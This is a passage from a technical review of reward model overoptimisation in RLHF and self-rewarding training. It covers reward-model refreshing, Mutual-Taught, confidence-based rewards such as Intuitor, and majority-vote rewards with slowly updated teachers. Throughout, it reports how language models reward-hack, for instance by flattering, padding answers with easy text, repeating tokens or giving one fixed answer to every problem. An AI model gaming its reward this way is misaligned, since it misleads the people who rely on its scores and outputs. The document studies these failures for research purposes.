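where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed. Moving further than about log M is useless or harmful. Doubling that useful distance means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. Their proof assumes that whoever picks the answers to compare knows nothing about their rewards. Comparisons of a partly trained policy's answers break this assumption, because earlier labels have already shaped those answers. The limit therefore applies to a reward model trained once, and refreshing might do better.

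### Four rounds of refreshing

Gao and colleagues also worked out what their formula would predict for refreshing. Suppose the policy covers the same total distance in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model that has the same α and β. Then

R_gold(d) = d · (α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score under a single reward model peaks at 1.36 and returns to zero at a distance of d = 7.4. Covering the same distance in four rounds, with the reward model refreshed each time, gives a gold score of 5.1. With k rounds, the formula makes the peak k times as high. This cannot continue indefinitely, and "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" expects the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

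Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts and the gold model labelled the answers. They trained a new reward model on these labels, then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They varied three choices in this procedure.

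| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | Using all of them was best |
| Reward for the policy | Newest model, the mean or minimum of all models' scores, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; mean and minimum improved most with larger ones |
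| Starting point for the policy | Original policy, latest policy, or a blend | Original policy was most robust |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that KL divergence, whichever comparisons the reward model was trained on. Keeping all the comparisons gives the last reward model four times as much data as the first, so part of its advantage comes from having more data. But a reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also beat the first-round model, which had the same number of labels, so fresh comparisons help even when the amount of data stays the same.

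For most methods the gains levelled off after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation. Restarting from the original policy worked best, although it discards earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round did not recover once they had overoptimised, even with a better reward model, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues link this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. Blending the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

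This seems to conflict with the prediction of Gao and colleagues, which assumes that each round continues from the last. But their formula describes many short rounds, while these policies trained well past the peak before anyone refreshed the reward model. Wolf and colleagues recommend stopping early when the next round will continue training the same policy.

Repeated rounds of retraining the reward model and the policy may not converge. A reward model is stable if retraining it on outputs from the policy it was used to train gives the same reward model. The standard convergence proof requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in those outputs, and policy training does not generally guarantee this.

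In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) refreshed the reward model much more often, updating both it and the policy after every 64 comparisons. They also requested labels for the pairs on which an ensemble of reward estimates disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 simulated human choices, their method matched one that collected 200,000 choices between the original policy's responses and trained the reward model once. An up-to-date reward model was not enough to keep training stable, since earlier online methods "tank" after some number of updates despite their fresh labels. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal.

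### Mutual-Taught: refreshing without new human labels

All these refreshes need new labels, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead updated the reward model using the policy's own outputs. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as the policy, an existing reward model of the same size, and about 60,000 prompts.

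In the policy step, the policy generates five answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The shortest answer with an above-average score becomes the preferred answer, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. The policy then trains on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, with a frozen copy of the starting policy as the reference.

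In the reward step, the policies from before and after that update answer the same new prompts. The method labels the newer policy's answer as better, and the reward model trains on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. The training data also include pairs labelled by the original reward model, so that the new model retains what the original learned. Training the reward model on either kind of data alone led to a worse policy.

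Several safeguards limit the damage from bad updates:

- During the policy step, the program saves a checkpoint every 50 updates and keeps the one that most often beats the previous policy on 2,000 prompts, as judged by the current reward model. If none wins at least 60% of the time, training stops.
- The program discards a pair if the current reward model scores the newer answer lower by more than one standard deviation of its scores.
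- Each refresh starts from the original reward model, so errors do not build up in its weights.

The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a GPT-4 model judges the answers, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Repeated DPO with a frozen reward model reached 47.2%, even though it used more prompts to train the policy. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, with almost all of the gain coming from reasoning questions.

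A longer run shows where the method breaks down. Shi and colleagues split the policy-training prompts into four parts and trained for four rounds.

| Round | Wins over the previous policy, by the reward model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

In the fourth round, the reward model still preferred the new policy, but the outside judge rated it worse. The 60% threshold rejected the new policy, which a simple majority rule would have kept. However, Shi and colleagues had set that threshold with the first round's 63.5% in mind, and one run is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

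### What new evidence each round brings

Each round of Mutual-Taught adds new prompts and answers but no independent judgement of those answers. It labels the newer policy's answer as better because that policy was trained to score well under the old reward model. Suppose the old reward model overrates flattery, so the newer policy flatters more and its answer scores 1 point higher, although people would be indifferent between the two answers. The 1-point gap implies a 0.73 probability that the newer answer is preferred. Human labels would split evenly, so the average update to the gap would be proportional to 0.5 − 0.73 = −0.23, which shrinks the error. Mutual-Taught always labels the newer answer as better, so its update is proportional to 1 − 0.73 = +0.27, which increases the error.

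The filter cannot catch this, because it removes only pairs on which the old reward model strongly disagrees with the label. Checkpoint selection relies on the same model. Pairs on which the old model slightly prefers the older answer can provide some correction, since the filter keeps them and their labels contradict the model. Shi and colleagues prove that the method converges, but the proof assumes that the labels are unbiased, and that assumption is in doubt. Scores on the outside tests still improved for three rounds, so "newer is better" was probably true often enough early on, when the policy had much room to improve.

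Evidence from mathematics is better because a rule can compare an answer with a known solution. *Cooper* (2025) describes a method that updates the reward model along with the policy. With a frozen reward model, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems dropped from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58%.

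Other methods tie the reward model more closely to the policy. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) refreshes the reward model at every training step from the policy's latest answers, without new human labels. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also takes the policy's internal activations as input, so updating the policy can change the score of an unchanged text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and reward model that adapt to each other without outside grounding can settle on shared shortcuts, and argues that human preference data remain necessary.

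Retraining a reward model to correct known exploits may only lead the policy to find new ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a clinical counselling model against a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and an outside benchmark score rose and then fell. The team retrained the reward model on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 new ones targeting the exploits they had found. A language-model judge and the old reward model, not psychologists, decided which answers were better in the new comparisons. Accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits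 were new.

Their preferred remedy keeps the reward model frozen and adds new evidence separately. Every five training steps, another language model reads a sample of the policy's answers and writes a penalty for any bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. At the end of training, the benchmark score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 using the frozen reward model alone. The method can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in the policy's answers.

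## A language model rewarded for its own confidence

In the methods above, the reward model is a separate network with its own weights. *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents Intuitor, a method that rewards a language model only for its confidence in its own answers, so the policy and the scorer share all their weights. Training needs no human ratings or answer key.

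### Self-certainty

Before writing each token (a word or a piece of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens with probabilities p_j, the distance of these probabilities from a uniform distribution U, in which every token has probability 1/V, is

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) · Σ_j log(V · p_j)

The self-certainty of an answer is the average of this quantity over all its token positions. The table shows the quantity for one position and a vocabulary of four tokens, alongside entropy, a more common measure of uncertainty. Other methods use negative entropy as a reward.

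| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |

The fourth row has higher self-certainty than the third, even though two tokens are almost equally likely in the fourth and one token has an 85% chance in the third. By entropy, the third row is more certain. The measures disagree because self-certainty depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to the unlikely tokens, and less on whether one token is far more likely than the rest.

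The score at each position also doesn't depend on which token the model then writes, so a token affects its answer's score only by changing the probabilities that come after it. The formula has no term for whether the answer is right. Zhao and colleagues rely on earlier findings that language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems, and that the most self-certain of many answers tends to be a good one.

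### Results against training on correct answers

Intuitor is GRPO with self-certainty in place of the usual reward. In the main experiments, the model writes seven answers to each problem, and answers with above-average self-certainty become more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near a frozen copy of the original model, but that copy is not used to score answers. Zhao and colleagues trained the model on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and compared the result with ordinary GRPO, which rewards answers that match the known solution. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH500) and two code tests (LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O).

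| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 55.3 | 63.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| Correct answers | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| Self-certainty | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 |

Rewarding confidence alone worked nearly as well in mathematics as rewarding answers that matched the answer key, and the 3B model did better on code, although it had trained only on mathematics. A random reward severely degraded the same model, so the gains depend on what the reward measures.

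Part of the improvement, though, comes from better formatting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on self-certainty and similar rewards and sorted its answers to MATH500 by whether they were right and whether they were in the required format. Over 20 updates, the number of answers that were both right and properly formatted rose from 260 to 288. The number of right answers in any format barely changed, from 291 to 289, so the model had learned to put answers it could already find into the required format.

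### A frozen scorer and a moving one

When a scorer shares weights with the policy, the usual advice is to freeze a copy of the scorer. Zhao and colleagues tried this, scoring every answer with the original model's self-certainty instead of the current policy's. Each update used 224 answers.

Around step 100, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The frozen scorer assigned very high confidence to that text, which raised the average confidence over the whole answer. Answers suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in the run with the online scorer, and training remained stable.

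The frozen scorer fails because the policy exploits it. Suppose an ordinary answer has an average self-certainty of 20, and the policy adds an equally long stretch of easy text that averages 26. The whole answer now scores 23. A frozen scorer keeps awarding those 3 extra points for the rest of the run, however heavily the policy relies on this padding.

With the online scorer, the size of the bonus can change as training makes the policy more confident in its ordinary reasoning. The average for the plain answer might rise to 25, and the same padding would then add only half a point. GRPO compares answers within a group, so half a point may have little effect next to the other differences between them. This would explain why the online scorer removed the blind spot, but Zhao and colleagues did not test the explanation and say only that the reward evolves with the policy.

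The scorer could just as easily shift in the other direction. If the policy has already begun to pad its answers, training on them makes it more confident in the padding as well. Something like this seems to have happened when Zhao and colleagues moved to larger models. Even before training, the 7B model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. Under the original settings, this habit grew with training even though the scorer was online. The team got stable runs by simplifying the prompt's instructions, lowering the learning rate and sampling more answers per problem. The prompt for the 3B model had included an instruction to stop after giving the answer.

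Updating Intuitor's scorer online also adds no new evidence about which answers are right. The update replaces the scorer's old errors with the new policy's errors, whereas retraining a reward model on new human labels corrects particular errors.

### Differentiating the confidence score

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the scorer online but changed how the optimiser used it. Self-certainty is a smooth function of the model's weights, so they could treat it as an ordinary loss and follow its gradient directly. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while the policy-gradient version trained stably.

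The difference corresponds to the two terms in the gradient of a self-referential reward, E[R · ∇ log π + ∇R]. Intuitor keeps the first term and applies a stop-gradient to the score. The direct version follows the second, which changes the weights so that the text scores higher. For a single position, the appendix to *No Free Lunch* derives the gradient of self-certainty with respect to the logit of token j, the raw number that the model converts into a probability:

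p_j − 1/V

Training pushes up tokens with above-average probability and pushes down those below average. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the pushes are +0.45, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.15. One step of size 1 raises the most likely token's probability from 0.70 to 0.81 and self-certainty from 0.43 to 0.73, whether or not that token is correct.

Self-certainty has no upper limit either. It rises from 2.08 to 3.80 when the favourite's probability goes from 0.97 to 0.997 and that of each of the others falls from 0.01 to 0.001. This gain is larger than the one from moving the favourite from 0.70 to 0.97, although the model would write almost the same text as before. As with the movable scores in the two-action example, the optimiser can keep increasing the reward without improving any choice.

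Intuitor's stop-gradient blocks this direct route, and under GRPO, raising all seven scores by the same amount would bring no benefit. But the scores can still drift because the weights are shared. Reinforcing a token that was already likely makes the distribution more peaked, which raises self-certainty as a side effect. The policy-gradient version should therefore drift in the same direction as the direct one, but more slowly. Experiments would have to show whether it stays stable in longer runs.

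### Five confidence rewards compared

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards that a model can compute without an answer key. Four measured the model's confidence, and the fifth measured agreement between its sampled answers (majority voting). The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 64 problems per update and eight answers to each problem, and tuned the settings separately for each reward.

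| Reward | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass through the data |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became very short |
| Average entropy at each token, reversed | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |

Rewarding a model for the probability it assigns to its whole answer favors short answers, whatever they contain, because that probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred give about 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but favors long, predictable answers instead. If a 100-token answer has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 300 tokens of repetition with an average entropy of 0.02 lowers the overall average to 0.14, which counts as higher confidence.

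Zhao and colleagues had found similar results with their own models. Rewarding low entropy made Qwen2.5-1.5B print a single character repeatedly, whatever the prompt. Rewarding the raw log-probability of answers made them shorter, and rewarding log-probability divided by answer length made them too long.

Self-certainty is an average too, so padding can raise it, as the frozen scorer showed. He and colleagues suggest that it lasts longer because it only pushes each distribution away from uniform, which is less aggressive than raising the probability of the chosen text. It was also unusually insensitive to the number of answers per problem and the number of updates per batch, but it improved accuracy only a little. The researchers conclude that every reward of this kind eventually fails, based on a convergence proof and on majority-vote runs that collapsed after about 1,000 steps, but their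 self-certainty runs ended well before 1,000 steps.

### Longer runs and other models

The table compares five studies that trained models on their own self-certainty with an online scorer.

| Study | Model | Training problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 in mathematics | Stable for 58 updates |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | The same 7,500 | Accuracy fell after about 20 updates |
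| Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | Accuracy fell from 73% to zero between updates 30 and 80 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17,000 in mathematics | Slow decline over about 270 updates |
| Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6,753 in programming | Early gains, then decline to 9.3% on LiveCodeBench by update 200 |

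The first study and the one by He and colleagues need not conflict. A decline that is slow over 270 updates could easily go unnoticed in 58, even though the updates in the shorter run were twice as large. He and colleagues also trained without a penalty for diverging from the original model. Zhao and colleagues considered that penalty important, mainly for tasks unlike the training data. Without it, their 3B model scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench instead of 15.3%.

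*No Free Lunch* is harder to reconcile with the original result. It used the same model, problems, number of problems per update and stated penalty, but eight answers per problem instead of seven. Some of the disagreement may come from settings that only appear to match, because the Intuitor paper gives two values for its learning rate and two for its penalty, each pair differing by a factor of ten. The method is sensitive to such settings. Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then got worse at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, but trained smoothly at 1 × 10⁻⁶.

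The run by Lu and colleagues rules out the strong reading of the original claim, that an online scorer prevents reward exploitation. The model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy fell to zero. In one example, a trained model repeatedly listed and rechecked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, which it had already computed. Its self-certainty on that problem was higher than at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy.

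None of these later studies repeated the comparison with a frozen scorer. A frozen scorer may still fail sooner, but the only evidence for that is one pair of runs.

A rise in confidence is harmless as long as right answers still score higher than wrong ones, which is the condition Chen and Pan set for a judge that shares weights with the policy. On MATH500, Zhao and colleagues found that their trained model separated its right and wrong answers better than a model trained on correct answers did. On code, however, Jin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Intuitor, found that after 105 updates confidence had risen for both right and wrong programs and the gap between them had shrunk.

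Another difference is that the programming model had already learned to reason at length. Its answers averaged about 7,300 tokens early in training. By update 100, the average had fallen to between 731 and 1,049 tokens under self-certainty and three similar rewards, compared with about 5,300 when the reward came from testing the program. Zhang and colleagues point to words such as "but" and "wait", which mark a change of direction in an argument. The model is typically unsure at such points, so leaving them out raises its average confidence but also removes some of its reconsidering. In their runs with Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words fell by more than a third in 80 updates.

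One practical response is to stop rewarding self-certainty early in training and switch to rewarding correct answers. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass with the first reward and a second pass with the other, and it reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes of rewarding correct answers. The switch works less well if it comes late. In the programming study, a model trained on self-certainty for 50 updates reached 15.1% on LiveCodeBench after 40 more updates with a test-based reward, about the level of a model trained with the test-based reward from the start. When the switch came after 105 updates, the same 40 updates brought the model to only 12.0%.

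Lu and colleagues instead made the reward harder to earn. Their method, SIF, sorts the tokens of each answer by certainty and compares answers at ten places along the ranking. An answer beats a rival if it is more certain in at least eight of those places, and it earns a reward only if it beats three quarters of its rivals. A few very confident stretches can no longer make up for doubtful ones. Accuracy on the training problems fell from 68.6% midway through the run to 24.6% at the end with Intuitor, but only from 75.2% to 71.1% with SIF.

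## Majority-vote rewards and slowly updated teachers

Self-certainty scores every token, so a model can raise it with padding or repetition, whereas a majority vote uses only the final answers. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns 1 if its answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. Yuxin Zuo and colleagues published this method in 2025 as Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL). At about the same time, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues proposed a very similar method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*

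Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and answers 142 four times, 109 twice, and 33 and 0 once each. The four attempts that end in 142 earn 1, whether or not 142 is right. If 142 is right, these are the rewards an answer key would give, but if the right answer is 109, training makes the model give that answer less often. The method relies on the most common answer being right more often than a single attempt. This is often true in mathematics, because correct attempts agree while mistakes tend to differ.

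The optimiser treats these rewards as constants, so no gradient passes through the vote. The votes still change during training because they come from the policy's own attempts.

### How one round changes the odds

He and colleagues work out what this reward does to a single problem. They start from the usual objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref. If the rewards r(y) stay fixed, the best policy is

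π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every attempt that ends in the leading answer has r = 1, so its probability grows by a factor of e^(1/β) before the rescaling. All other attempts have r = 0 and a factor of 1. If p is the leading answer's share of attempts under the reference policy and p* its share under the best policy, then

p* / (1 − p*) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

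One round therefore multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72, so a leading answer with a share of 0.40 rises to 0.64 as its odds increase from 0.67 to 1.81.

He and colleagues then use the new policy as the reference for the next round. The table compares this with keeping the original policy as the reference throughout.

| Round | Share if the reference moves | Share if the reference stays fixed |
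|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.64 |

Repeating the vote makes no difference to either column. With a fixed reference, the same answer wins even if the program holds a new vote every round, so the rewards and the best policy stay the same. With a moving reference, the share would still approach 1 if the program held one vote at the start and stored the result. The growing certainty on a single problem is therefore not evidence that updating the vote does harm.

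A fixed reference limits the share meaningfully only if β is large. He and colleagues did most of their runs without a KL penalty, and when they tested one, they set β to 0.005. At that value, one round multiplies the odds by e^200 (about 7 × 10^86), so the share ends up practically at 1 even with a fixed reference. This fits their finding that adding the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

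### What the convergence theorem assumes

He and colleagues prove that the share of attempts that end in the initially most common answer converges to 1. In the limit, the model produces only these attempts, in the same relative proportions as in the original model.

As stated in the main text, the theorem assumes that the leading answer never changes and that its share rises in every round. The second assumption is too weak, because a share can keep rising without converging to 1, as in 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on towards 0.60. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's best policy. The stated convergence rate, in which the remaining gap is multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, holds only if every update covers the whole distance. With β = 1 and updates that cover a tenth of the distance, the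 gap eventually shrinks by about 6% per round instead of 63%.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time, with 1,024 attempts per vote. On four problems, the answer that led at the start never lost its lead, and its share of the attempts rose from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8% over 50 steps.

The theorem describes a model becoming certain of its answers, which need not make it less accurate. Suppose a model is right on 40% of its attempts at a set of problems, and its majority answer is right on 55% of the problems. If no majority answer changes during training, the trained model will be right on 55% of its attempts. Its accuracy on these problems can end up below 55% only if some correct majority answers are replaced, and the theorem assumes this doesn't happen.

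### One answer for every problem

In practice, the most common answer to a problem does change during training. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 problems per step, with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on held-out competition problems. With each of three training sets, its accuracy peaked at about twice the original model's. With two of the sets, it matched a model trained with the correct answers.

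The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached, then collapsed as the self-assigned reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the answer 1. As Shafayat and colleagues point out, this is an optimal policy for the objective, since a model that always gives the same answer always matches its own majority vote.

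*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model trained on majority votes correctly worked out that m = 109, n = 33 and m + n = 142, but then gave 0 as its final answer. The paper also compares Qwen3-4B-Base before and after such a collapse.

| Test | Before collapse | After collapse |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.4% | 2.8% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 64.1% | 4.9% |
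| CRUX (code) | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 51.1% | 50.2% |

Scores hardly moved on the code and knowledge tests, which do not use the boxed final answer that the vote had rewarded. The model seems to have kept most of its ability to reason but learned a bad habit in how it gives the final answer. The incoherent text in the SRT run suggests that the damage can extend beyond the final answer.

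This kind of collapse depends on updating the vote. If the program stores the original model's votes, answering 1 earns a reward only on problems where the stored answer is 1. With an online vote, it earns a reward on any problem where most of the model's current attempts answer 1. Once the model answers 1 often enough to form a majority on some problems, training strengthens the habit, and 1 can become the majority answer on more of them.

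Shafayat and colleagues saved majority answers from the original model and trained a policy to match them. Training was much more stable than with SRT, and accuracy was comparable. They concluded that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit and can contribute to instability.

A run by He and colleagues seems to contradict this. They sampled eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems, computed the rewards once, and used them for 1,024 updates. The policy came to agree with the vote completely, and its accuracy on three other tests fell to zero. But they froze the attempts as well as the votes, so the policy trained on text from an increasingly outdated version of itself. In their other experiments, the smallest update size caused collapse within 20 steps even when the votes were regularly renewed. The stale attempts could therefore explain the result even if the stored votes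 did no harm.

### Longer runs and smaller datasets

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, using an online majority vote as the reward, and varied the settings one at a time. Early in training, the model matched or beat one trained on correct answers. How long this lasted depended heavily on the settings.

| Setting | When training collapsed |
|---|---|
| One problem per update instead of 64 | Within 20 steps |
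| 32 attempts per problem | Within 180 steps |
| 16 attempts per problem | Within 220 steps |
| 8 or fewer attempts per problem | Not within one pass through the data |
| The most stable combination, in a longer run | Around 1,000 steps, or about four passes |

More attempts make each vote more reliable, but they also made the collapse happen sooner. He and colleagues suggest that a larger group strengthens the push towards the leading answer. They regard the eventual collapse as a basic limit of such rewards, because tuning only delayed it. The experiments support this conclusion for this model and dataset, but the theorem does not, because it assumes that the leading answers stay the same.

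The starting model also matters. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while for a Qwen model that had already trained on worked reasoning, over 80% of the rewards were still correct at the end. He et al. define a model's collapse step as the point where fewer than 1% of the vote's rewards match those of an answer key. Across seven models, a later collapse step was associated with larger gains from ordinary training on correct answers. They recommend the collapse step as a low-compute test for choosing a model and say that it requires no labels, although measuring it as they define it requires the correct answers.

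In runs of 600 updates with 32 problems each, training collapsed on datasets of 512 or more problems but never on datasets of 32 or 128. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. The KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057 after training on 32 problems, and more than twice that after training on 512.

Even wrong majority votes did little harm at this scale. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers was right, yet the model's accuracy on two other tests had improved. Part of the benefit of these rewards evidently does not come from learning right answers.

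Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that small training sets are safe because training on them soon stops changing the policy. When they trained on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the model soon gave the same answer on every attempt at a problem. All attempts then earn a reward of 1, so their advantages are zero. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the attempts still disagree, and the model can easily create agreement by giving the same answer to all of them. He and colleagues also conjecture that fitting a few problems may require only local changes to the weights.

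Problem difficulty also matters. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO and saw no collapse in three passes. Choosing problems by how often the original model agreed with itself worked as well as choosing them by its accuracy, so easy problems can be selected without an answer key. They also found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, so a small set of problems with known answers is enough to decide when to stop.

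### A teacher that follows slowly

Stored votes cannot improve as the policy improves. Co-rewarding-II, one of the methods in *Co-rewarding*, instead takes votes from a teacher that is a moving-average copy of the policy, like some target networks in Q-learning. At each step, the teacher and the policy both attempt a problem eight times. The teacher's most common answer becomes the label, and each of the policy's attempts earns 1 if it matches.

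The teacher's weights follow the EMA formula from the first section, with β rising from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At first the teacher closes 1% of the gap to the policy per step, and by the end only 0.01%. After a run of 300 steps, the original model's weights still make up about 22% of the teacher. The method needs little extra memory because the teacher replaces the reference model that GRPO already holds for its KL penalty, but it has to generate twice as many attempts.

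Zhang and colleagues compared this teacher with an online vote and with a teacher that never changes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of the label | Qwen3-8B: MATH500 | Qwen3-8B: GSM8K | Qwen3-8B: AMC | Llama-3.2-3B: MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B: GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 71.0 | 17.6 |
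| Frozen teacher | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 76.7 | 17.9 |
| EMA teacher | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 49.8 | 78.6 | 19.7 |
| Answer key | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 49.4 | 78.2 | 25.9 |

The EMA teacher beat both alternatives in every column. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, a difference of two or three points could be chance, but the gain of more than five points over the frozen teacher on GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, is less likely to be. The online vote's scores seem to come from checkpoints saved before the collapse, so they look better than they would at the end of training. For Qwen3-4B-Base, at least, the paper elsewhere labels the same scores as pre-collapse.

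With Qwen3-4B-Base, about 25% of the frozen teacher's labels were correct throughout the run. The accuracy of the online vote's labels rose briefly and then fell to zero, while the EMA teacher's labels kept getting more accurate.

These runs also separate the effect of the vote from that of the reference policy. Training collapsed with an online vote and a fixed reference, but remained stable with the EMA teacher and a moving reference. The KL penalty was so small that the reference hardly mattered, and the source of the label decided the outcome. The calculation for a single problem would have suggested the opposite.

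The delay helps because the policy's new habits are not rewarded immediately. If the policy starts to answer 0 on a problem where the teacher's answer is still 142, those attempts earn nothing, and training pushes the policy back. This correction works only while the habit is too rare to change the teacher, and a slow drift in the policy would eventually change the teacher too. The longest runs lasted about 330 steps, whereas the most stable setting tested by He and colleagues took 1,000 steps to collapse. The results therefore don't show whether the EMA teacher prevents collapse or only delays it.

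*Co-rewarding* also tests a remedy without a teacher, in which another language model rephrases each problem. The majority answer to the rephrased version becomes the label for the original, and vice versa. Training was stable on the MATH problems but collapsed on DAPO. Both votes come from the current policy, so if it answers 0 to everything, its answers still match the labels. Combining rephrased problems with the EMA teacher worked slightly better on average than using the teacher alone.

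### A delayed baseline for useful thoughts

Delayed copies can also provide a baseline for a reward. In Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, the aim is to teach a model to reason while it learns from ordinary text. Before predicting the next token of a document, the model writes a short thought. The reward is the amount by which the thought improves the prediction:

r = log p_θ(next token | text, thought) − log p_φ(next token | text)

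The first term of the reward uses the current model with the thought. The second uses an exponential moving average (EMA) copy of the model without the thought. At each step, this copy moves 0.1% of the way toward the current model. The optimiser treats the whole reward as a constant and adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens in the thought.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose a delayed copy as the baseline over two simpler options. They argue that the evolving model would drift too far from a frozen baseline for the comparison to be useful, and that a baseline that tracked the model without delay would push the difference towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

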